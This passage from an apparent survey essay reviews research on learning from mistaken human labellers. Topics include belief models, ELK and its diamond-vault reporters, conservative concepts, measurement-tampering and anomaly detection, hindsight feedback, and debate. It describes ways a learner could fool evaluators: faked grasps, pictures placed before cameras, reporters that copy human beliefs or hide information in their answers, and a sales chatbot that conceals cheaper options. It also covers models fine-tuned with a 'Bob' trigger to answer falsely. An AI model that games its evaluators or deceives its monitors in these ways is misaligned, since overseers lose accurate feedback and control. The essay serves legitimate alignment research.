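Suppose a risky action leads to a junction where the agent will win or lose 1 point, while the safe action leads to 0. A labeller who expects the agent to win 90 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.8, so with β = 1 she prefers it 69 per cent of the time. If the trained agent wins only 40 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2. Her choice shows that she values winning, but an algorithm that copies it will teach the agent to take a bad risk.

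Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy that training on the given clips can produce. They compare a labeller who holds that belief with one who misjudges a single action by δ. Their theorem says that the resulting policies differ in return by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the step before. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 2 points could cost up to 20, because in the worst case the agent repeats the bad action for ever. A refined version multiplies the bound by the discounted share of time that the agent spends in the affected situation. If that is 5 per cent, the loss is at most 1 point.

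The theorem assumes noiseless choices between single steps and a policy that can satisfy every preference exactly. Its proof also requires the ideal belief to give each action its correct value, since a belief that merely ranked the actions correctly could be very close to one that reversed them. The paper's extension to several misjudgements uses only the largest one, which seems too optimistic. If the labeller underrates the best action by 1 point and overrates a rival by 1, she could prefer a rival that is almost 2 points worse.

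Dandekar and colleagues also trained agents on simulated preferences in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. Each agent chose random actions some of the time, and the simulated labeller made an assumption, possibly wrong, about how often this happened. The table gives the average return.

| Labeller assumes | Agent 0% random | Agent 10% random | Agent 30% random | Agent 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
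| 0% random | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% random | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% random | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% random | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent that was 10 per cent random, assuming perfect control worked twice as well as assuming the correct 10 per cent. Smaller mistakes didn't always give better results, since the agent that was 50 per cent random did worst when the labeller assumed 10 per cent. The results support the claim that beliefs about ability matter, but they don't show that correcting those beliefs will always help.

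### Priming people with a crash

To test real labellers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to judge a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, but in one clip it drove faster and left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow car.

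After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

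The researchers used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the attention checks excluded 113 people. Seeing the crash might also have made people more nervous about driving in general without changing what they thought of this car. To address this, they asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies. Replies from people who had seen the crash scored lower for safety, which suggests the video did affect their view of the car.

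Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers what the current agent can do before asking for their preferences, and updating the examples as training continues. They warn that the examples must be representative, because trainers could steer the labels by selecting flattering clips. A learner that chose its own clips could steer the labels in the same way.

### Values and errors from the same behaviour

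A learner that doesn't know the labeller's beliefs might try to infer them together with her values. But without further assumptions, it can't use a person's behaviour to work out both her values and how she makes choices (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, cited by Lang and colleagues).

In the two-camera example, scores of 0.6 from the front and −0.2 from the side fit three labellers equally well: one who is certain of a grasp and values it at 0.6, one who is 80 per cent sure and values it at 0.8, and one who is 50 per cent sure and values it at 1.4. More feedback on the same views can't show which description is true.

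An even worse alternative reverses the sign of β and of every value. This leaves the Boltzmann formula unchanged, because σ(βd) = σ((−β)(−d)). A labeller who usually picks what she values more therefore behaves exactly like someone with opposite values who usually picks what she values less. Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the reversed account, which is hardly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*.

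The result is a strong objection to learning everything from choices, but it doesn't rule out belief models. Trainers can use evidence from outside the feedback, such as by asking the labeller how sure she is that the hand has grasped the ball, or by studying how people judge distance in video. This still requires assumptions, for example that her stated confidence is the confidence she uses when scoring, but they are easier to check than a complete account of her values.

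The remaining uncertainty may also be harmless. In the example, any belief between 50 and 100 per cent gives a grasp a value between 1.4 and 0.6, well above the hover's −0.2. The assumption that people usually choose what they think is better rules out the reversed account. But with the two nearly identical cameras, an error of three percentage points was enough to make the learner prefer hovering. So whether the limit matters in practice depends on how different good and bad outcomes look in the available views.

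### A model of how to fool the labeller

A good model of the labeller's beliefs also predicts which fakes will fool her. For example, it predicts that a hover seen from the front will score 0.6, which a learner aiming at approval could exploit. In Lang and Forré's proposal, the learner aims at real grasps instead of approval only because engineers move the probe from the network that represents the labeller's beliefs to the one that represents what happened. If they left it where it was, it would reward whatever looked like a grasp to her.

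A capable learner would probably pick up this knowledge from human writing even without a belief model. With one, the learner can at least treat a wrong label as a mistake and keep the real strawberry as the goal, which ordinary RLHF does not allow. Engineers can also use the belief model only for reward learning, so that the policy has no direct access to it, although the policy may still learn what fools labellers by trial and error.

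This reply assumes the belief model is accurate where it matters. Suppose the labeller misses a vulnerability and the belief model predicts that she noticed it. Her good score then makes vulnerabilities look acceptable, and the policy learns to write more of them. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the return function is learned from observations but has to evaluate full courses of events, and that the policy then seeks out behaviour that was rare or absent before. A return function can therefore look accurate on the labeller's past feedback and still fail on what the policy produces.

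## Selecting the intended concept among those that fit the labels

A belief model requires someone to work out what the labeller believed. Other proposals leave the labels unchanged and give the learner a rule for choosing among the concepts that fit them. The rule has to select "real strawberry" over "looks real to the labeller" when both fit the labels.

### Keeping the concept upstream

Yudkowsky suggested starting with a learner that builds a causal model of the room, with separate parts for the object on the pedestal, the labeller and the button. The trainers would tell it to find a simple, direct relation between the object and the button presses. They would forbid any relation that passes through the labeller's psychology or the force on the button, because those parts of the model are too complicated or too far downstream.

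This deals with the banana peel, because a peel on the control-room floor is not a property of anything on the pedestal. The learner therefore has to treat the mislabelled scarf as noise.

The believed concept is harder to exclude. Suppose the labeller's belief depends only on the object in front of her, and write it as b(x), where x is the object's full physical description. A rule can then pick out the objects with b(x) = 1 using only their shape, colour and gloss. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that the learner may start to reason about properties of the object so complicated that they contain an implicit model of the labeller. The learner would then be using the relation that the trainers blocked during training, in a form they didn't think to block.

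The ban does lengthen the description of the believed concept. A learner that already models people well can refer to the labeller's judgement, but under the ban it must describe that judgement using shapes and colours, which might take 1,000 extra bits. With 20 lookalikes in every 1,000 objects, as in the earlier calculation, "real strawberry" then has the smaller total for 1,000 objects but not for 10,000.

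Yudkowsky thought machine learning might still select the intended concept. An algorithm could detect rules about people in the part of the model that describes objects, or force everything it infers about the labeller into the part that describes the labeller. Trainers could also cap the concept's complexity once it sorts the examples well enough. In the example, a cap 500 bits above the complexity of "real strawberry" would exclude the 1,000-bit rule no matter how many labels are added. It would also exclude any legitimate refinement that needs more than 500 extra bits, such as a long rule about misshapen fruit.

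*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes another way to look for upstream features. A learner has to put a sandwich in a room, and its trainers show it one state of the world, G, that is known to contain a sandwich. The learner compresses each state S into a short list of features φ(S), choosing the features that best predict what it would observe after various future actions. It then scores each state by how close φ(S) is to φ(G).

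A printed picture of a sandwich might look real on camera, but it leads to different observations than a real sandwich once the camera moves. Features that predict those observations should therefore distinguish the two. Similarly, features that predict what somebody would see after cutting open a strawberry should distinguish a plastic one from a real one.

Taylor and colleagues found a case where this fails. If the learner plugs its own sensors into a simulated world, every future observation can match those from a real sandwich. They suggested requiring the features to change slowly. Just before plugging itself in, the learner could still look around and find no sandwich, so the features should then be far from φ(G), and the requirement would keep them far away afterwards. They presented this as an idea to formalise and test.

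### Staying close to the examples

A learner could also avoid strange instances without deciding exactly where the concept ends. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. They want a conservative concept that excludes such edge cases but still allows a new screwdriver that isn't an exact copy of any example. Yudkowsky says a conservative system given the strawberry task would buy the same brand from the same supermarket as the people in the training cases.

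One suggestion is to count only unambiguous instances. In "knows what it knows" learning, the learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, classifies a case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. Suppose the plausible hypotheses are "real strawberry", "looks real to the labeller" and "button pressed". An ordinary strawberry in plain view satisfies all three, but a plastic one fails the first, so the learner would not classify it without asking. The learner can therefore supply acceptable fruit without finding out which hypothesis is right.

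This works only while "real strawberry" stays on the list. If the labeller mistook 20 fakes for real strawberries, a learner that treats the labels as correct may drop the true hypothesis, and plastic fruit then fits every hypothesis that remains. The theory also requires one hypothesis on the list to be correct. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient methods existed only for simple families of hypotheses.

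*Learning a concept using only positive examples* gives conservatism a number. Its running example is a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom, but strawberries will do. Let b(x) be the probability of strawberry x among naturally produced ones, and f(x) the probability that the learner makes x. The learner's "bits of unnaturalness" are

k = max over x of log₂(f(x) / b(x)).

If the learner samples natural strawberries and keeps only those it is able to make, and one in eight qualifies, then k = 3. Since f(x) is never more than 2^k times b(x), any harm c(x) that can't be negative satisfies

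E_f[c] ≤ 2^k · E_b[c].

At 3 bits, the learner's strawberries are on average at most eight times as harmful as natural ones.

If c(x) is 1 for plastic and 0 for fruit, the same inequality limits the share of fakes in the learner's output. If none of the natural examples is plastic, the learner makes no plastic. But if 2 per cent of the supposedly natural examples are fakes that fooled everyone, up to 16 per cent of the learner's output could be plastic. Conservatism limits how far the learner can amplify the labeller's mistakes, which is useful when the learner searches for those mistakes, but it doesn't correct them.

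Conservatism makes the learner much less useful. Any new production method makes things that the old methods were unlikely to make, so a strict limit could leave the learner unable to act. A loose limit gives little protection, since at 20 bits the bound on harm is about a million times the natural level. The limit also weakens with repetition. If each strawberry may have 3 bits of unnaturalness, a batch of 100 independent ones may have 300.

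Christiano (2016), commenting on the burrito problem, asked which kind of error conservatism should prevent. The trainers may hope that the learner extends "burrito" to new cases as they intend, or they may define a burrito as whatever some process they can run would accept, given enough time. He felt hopeless about the first version. In the second, he argued, a learner that can learn "definitely a burrito" can already use that concept to earn a high reward, so conservative concepts need little separate work. For a strawberry, though, the second version defines the goal by what a checker believes, even if that checker is slow and careful.

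### The diamond in the vault

The proposals so far try to shape the learner's goal. If the learner knows the fruit is plastic, the trainers could instead ask it about the fruit and reject the plan based on its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. The problem is often called ELK, after the report's title.

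In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes recent video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

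To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent in some form that the picture will be there. Engineers therefore attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

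Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

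| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The easy cases include only the first two rows, so both reporters get a perfect score in training. If the labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Similarly, the believed concept fits a fooled labeller's labels better than the intended concept does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and ask how to choose between the reporters when every label is correct.

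Christiano and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely. They adopted this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems become more capable than people, when it would be too late to develop another.

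For most of their test worlds, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the labeller both make inferences with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets may have no variables in common. They call the task of matching the nets ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to describe the world.

### Labels from the thief

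Better training cases might distinguish the intended concept from others that fit the labels. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. The operator knows that the diamond is gone even if no observer can tell, much as trainers who cast a strawberry in plastic know its label. A reporter that copies the observers then gets some answers wrong.

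The breaker replies with a human simulator that thinks harder. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that checks all 100 would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

The builder can use AI assistants to teach people that physics, but the simulator can then copy the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues argue that acquiring some knowledge by training a predictor may also take less computing power than any process that people can follow. In that case the predictor would still contain knowledge that its labellers lacked, unless the trainers used far more computing power on the explanations than on the predictor.

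### Penalties on the reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, a penalty on another property, such as complexity, might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only has to locate each fact in the predictor. A complexity penalty should therefore favour the translator, especially if the reporter answers only one kind of question and so needs to locate only a few facts.

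A very large predictor is the counterexample to selecting whichever has the shorter description. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe, and each layer of abstraction between the predictor's terms and ours adds 2,000 bits to the translator. If the predictor models the world as molecules, with three layers to cross, the translator takes 6,000 bits and is selected. If it models the world as physical fields, with six layers to cross, the translator takes 12,000 bits and the simulator is selected instead. The simulator's size is the same in both cases because it simulates the same people.

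This removes an advantage of the strawberry calculations, where "real strawberry" was the shorter description. A concept that is simple for us may need a long description in the learner's own terms.

Penalising computation looks more promising. The simulator has to work through a person's whole chain of inference to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, looking up an answer may itself be slow, and a person's inferences about the training cases may be fairly easy to reproduce. Adding very hard cases doesn't necessarily help, because neither reporter could read an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever set of training cases might still give the translator a lasting speed advantage, but left the question open.

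They also tried a version of the upstream restriction. The predictor computes the video last, so the video is the most downstream result a reporter can rely on. The builder penalises the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce the predictor's results that it reads. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because what a viewer will conclude depends on it.

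The breaker answers with a more careful thief, who will steal only if nobody can find out, and who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond. After the tampering, the thief may or may not steal the diamond, but people are certain to believe it is safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or people will think so. That answer is wrong if the theft happens.

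This seems to me the most instructive counterexample, because it also applies to Yudkowsky's restriction. A predictor can compute events in a different order from their causal order in the world. The labeller's belief comes after the theft, but the predictor can compute what the belief will be before it computes whether there is a theft.

Another penalty uses the fact that the translator depends on details of one particular predictor. If engineers rearranged the predictor's internal variables, the translator would produce gibberish, while the simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by checking whether the predictor is the expected one and answering nonsense if it isn't. This check adds little complexity to the reporter when the predictor is simple to describe,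 as a huge simulation governed by a few physical laws would be.

Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. For example, two plans might be nearly identical, except that tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious. A bad reporter must therefore find a set of false answers that passes every consistency check a person can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a set always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would reveal the truth. They are less sure that finding it would take less work than honest translation, and they call their argument here "very far from watertight".

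Despite these counterexamples, they were optimistic. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. They also found it plausible that plain training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail.

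### What the prize entries added

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 further proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000 each. ARC gave prizes to entries that overcame every counterexample it had listed, and then described a new counterexample to each type of winning entry.

Many entrants started from a pair of cases with the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the translator gives different answers. The trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more when the video stays the same.

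A human simulator can earn this reward by guessing. Suppose the video would leave a person 90 per cent confident that the diamond is there. The simulator can use irrelevant details of the predictor's internal activity as a random number and answer "no" a tenth of the time, which gives its answers an entropy of 0.47 bits. If thieves take the diamond in 2 per cent of such cases, the translator's answers have an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the simulator gets the larger reward. It hardly ever guesses wrong on the easy training cases, where people are sure of the answer.

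Several winners required the answers to be useful as well as variable. A second AI system would use them for some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal activity, and the reporter would get a higher reward if they helped. A dishonest reporter could then use its answers as a code. If people don't know the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, arbitrary replies can carry 20 bits, while honest replies carry about 9 if each has a 90 per cent chance of being "yes". Trainers can strip out variations in wording and check that the answers are consistent, but the reporter can still encode information in its answers about facts that the video doesn't settle, such as whether anyone tampered in a case of possible tampering.

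Sam Marks's winning entry used continuity to distinguish the translator from the simulator. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt takes about 2 milliseconds and falls between two frames of the video. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator gives the same answer, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The trainers could penalise jumps like that, but they would need a way to measure how much the world has changed. The amount of change inside the predictor may be a poor measure. If it stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" is a small change to the predictor but a large one to the world it describes.

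Other winners proposed training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that direct translation would be the easiest method for its reporter, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting that at first has little influence on its predictions. Translating the new method would require a large addition to the reporter, while simulating a person might require a smaller one. The reporter could then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

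Some entrants wanted to train several reporters and trust them only when they agreed. This is the conservative rule again, and it too requires the group to include at least one direct translator. With one in the group, a plan that hides a theft can't get a unanimous "yes". If all the reporters are human simulators, their agreement is no evidence that the plan is safe.

### Whether the labels could ever determine the answer

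Some critics doubt that the problem has a well-defined solution. *Implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that somebody has solved it and asks what would follow. The imagined method starts from a set of correctly labelled easy cases and is guaranteed to produce a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The trainers could then repeatedly add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. A small set of labels about simple matters would therefore seem to be enough to produce an oracle for very hard ones.

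According to the essay, this is implausible because how a concept extends to new cases can depend on what people care about. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A diamond mirrored in the same way is still a good diamond. Labels about ordinary dogs and diamonds don't seem to contain the information that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

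The argument has weak points, and the essay reports no formal contradiction. Repeating the method need not lead to a perfect oracle, because each round might only extend a rule about documents to those with one more blank space at the end. This could go on for ever without answering anything difficult. Repetition also can't add information to the original labels, although it might draw out information already there.

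Christiano and colleagues had also limited their aim to questions with an unambiguous answer. A reporter may answer "ambiguous", and a planner can then choose another plan that gets a clear "yes". This reply works for the case of the thief, because a diamond that has left the building is plainly not in the vault. It is less convincing for the case of the dog, because an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about a dog whose organs all work.

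They apply the same limit to a strawberry that an AI system builds from scratch. They ask where it came from, rather than requiring the reporter to decide whether it is really a strawberry, since people may not agree on which arrangements of atoms count. If somebody picked it from a plant that grew from an earlier plant's seed, the questions eventually lead back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. A strawberry with no such history fails the test however good it is. As with conservative concepts, this rejects some acceptable strawberries to avoid having to draw a difficult boundary.

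Another criticism, from formal logic, is that ELK is really a problem of either science or interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. The labels specify which sentences should come out true, but there are many ways to match words to a large network's internal variables. Some would make all the labeller's sentences true while matching "diamond" to the predictor's variable for eggs. To rule these out, the trainers would need to know either what is true in the vault, which is a question for science, or what the predictor's variables mean, which is a question for interpretability.

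The point about science applies less to ARC's version of the problem, because the reporter only has to pass on what the predictor has already worked out, not discover anything itself. The point about interpretability has more force, because a direct translator has to match words to what the predictor's variables mean. Critics of this kind have suggested training the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, but they concede that it would also imitate the experts' systematic mistakes. The experts would then be the labellers, and they would be labelling the predictor's internal workings instead of the fruit.

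### Experiments with models that give false answers

Early experiments tested whether a network's internal activity contains the truth when its output doesn't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity for questions without "Bob" and applied them to questions with "Bob".

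The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the test questions were also harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent. The probes worked best in the middle layers, before the model had determined its output. These results give some support to ARC's hope that a simple reporter trained on easy cases will stay honest on harder ones. But the researchers created the false answers by fine-tuning models that could already answer correctly, which may have left the original knowledge easy to find.

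*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) presents four text datasets that more closely resemble the vault example. In each, several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. A model learns to predict the measurements, and a detector then has to separate the cases where the outcome really occurred from those where something tampered with all the measurements at once. The paper's detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

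ARC had already turned to a more general version of this task, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposed explaining why the predictor forecasts that a diamond will be visible in ordinary cases, and raising an alarm when it forecasts this for a different reason. The alarm has to distinguish "the diamond appears because it is there" from any other cause, but it doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts. By 2024, ARC was presenting anomaly detection as one of the main intended uses of its mathematical work on explaining neural networks.

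*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested simpler forms of anomaly detection on models like those with the "Bob" trigger. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous answers very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similarly negative theoretical result for training on answers alone when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes.

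None of these experiments includes a learner that models the person who labels its cases. The quirky models responded to a name, and Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on correct answers, so no labeller was mistaken. The models in the tampering datasets predicted measurements, not a person's beliefs. In Burns and colleagues' weak-supervision experiments, some students could reproduce their supervisor's errors, but the supervisors were models. Williams and colleagues studied a system that learnt which simulated users it could exploit, but they tested filters and safety data, not ways of selecting a concept.

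Yudkowsky's suggested toy model would test this directly if the experimenters withheld part of it until the test. During training, the learner would be unable to predict the labeller's mistakes. Only during the test could it discover a new regularity in those mistakes, or a new way to reach the button. The experimenters could then check whether a selection rule that kept the learner on real strawberries in training still did so once the believed concept became easier to find.

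## Giving the labeller better evidence

The white lines that fixed the robot hand problem gave the evaluators a better view without changing the learning rule. Several newer methods also change what the labeller knows when she judges, then train on her answers as usual. Each can correct only the mistakes that its extra evidence exposes.

### Judging after the consequences

A shopper who has just talked to a chatbot doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended has the resolution she needs. If she rates the conversation immediately, her rating depends on what she expects, and the chatbot has influenced her expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking for feedback after she has seen the outcome. Real outcomes take time and can hurt people, so their method simulates them:

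1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what follows from an action, predicts whether the purchase meets the customer's needs.
3. The customer compares this shop's service with another's, knowing how both purchases turned out.
4. RLHF or DPO trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

The world model's predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim about a product can't improve the predicted outcome. Training therefore doesn't reward lying, even if the world model is inaccurate. But if the world model overrates a product, training will still favour recommending it.

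Liang and colleagues set a customer's true utility at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility was −0.71. Training it on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

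The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from another pair of trained chatbots. Each person rated the service twice on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the second rating, buyers learnt whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
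| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. However, the people in this study only tested the chatbots, and a language model supplied all the training feedback. Its choices did match the majority choice of human participants in each of ten scenarios.

Hindsight doesn't help with consequences that arrive after the labeller has given her verdict. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting off the future after N steps changes the difference in return between two courses of events by at most

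γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound covers only what happens after the cut-off, and assumes that the labeller judges everything before it correctly. Someone who has to eat the strawberry before pressing the button will reject plastic, but she may approve fruit with a tasteless, slow-acting poison.

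She may also never learn about the alternatives. In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models were suitable, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer would learn that the purchase met the requirement, but not that a cheaper model would have met it too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limited form of hindsight can still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

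### Many cheap labels and a few trusted ones

Trainers who can afford some trusted labels have to decide how many cheap ones to give up for them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks. A small language model supplied the cheap labels at a notional 10 cents each, and correct labels cost $1. The researchers trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones. These were the best results for each budget:

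| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget regimes. With a very small budget, trainers should buy only cheap labels, because they can't afford enough correct ones for the model to learn the task. With a large budget, they should buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture works best, because cheap labels improve the model until more of them add little, and correct ones then improve it further. At $257, the best mixture splits the money roughly evenly between the two kinds. At $1,025, 30 per cent of the labels are cheap, but they account for only about 4 per cent of the cost.

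Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, about 1,000 labels did not reliably elicit an 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with ten labels.

A labeller fooled by plastic strawberries poses a harder problem, because the trusted labels have to include some of the objects that fool her. If 2 per cent of objects are convincing fakes and an expert cuts open 50 at random, the expert has a 36 per cent chance of finding none. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the cases where the model was least certain after the first stage, which raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at the $257 budget. But a model that has firmly learnt "looks real to the labeller" is confident about a good fake, so this method may never send one to the expert. Trainers could add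 fakes they made themselves to the objects with trusted labels.

The experiments don't show how well the mixture would correct human mistakes, because the cheap labels came from a small model rather than people. Mallen and Belrose also had no tests reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99 per cent, where rare fakes would matter most.

### Judges who hear both sides

Trainers can help the labeller judge each case instead of replacing her with an expert. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and the labeller, acting as judge, decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose whatever the other conceals.

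In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 per cent unaided. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer whether or not it is true. Ordinary RLHF is closer to consultancy, because the labeller hears only from the system she is judging.

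Part of the gain came from the debaters' access to the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which debaters had no such advantage and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The paper's own five experiments, with 507 participants in total, also gave the debaters no private documents. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns.

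Individual judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished about 9 points higher. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

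A judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time still gets 42.4 per cent of labels wrong. Even if those errors were random, a learner would need about 43 times as many labels as from a perfect judge, according to Angluin and Laird's formula, and extra labels would not correct systematic errors.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate also helped people assess claims about COVID-19. They were right 70.1 per cent of the time with debate, and fewer of them abandoned correct beliefs than with a single adviser.

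### When help makes judges worse

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.068). When panels of similar judges discussed the case, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in more varied panels.

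People may also defer to the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time, then asked them to judge its answers. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was known to answer 75 per cent of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

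A judge who always defers to the model would be right on 75 per cent of those questions, but her labels would be useless for correcting it because she would approve all its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should check whether a method beats simple deference. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed both people and models alone. Part of that success probably came from people already knowing answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

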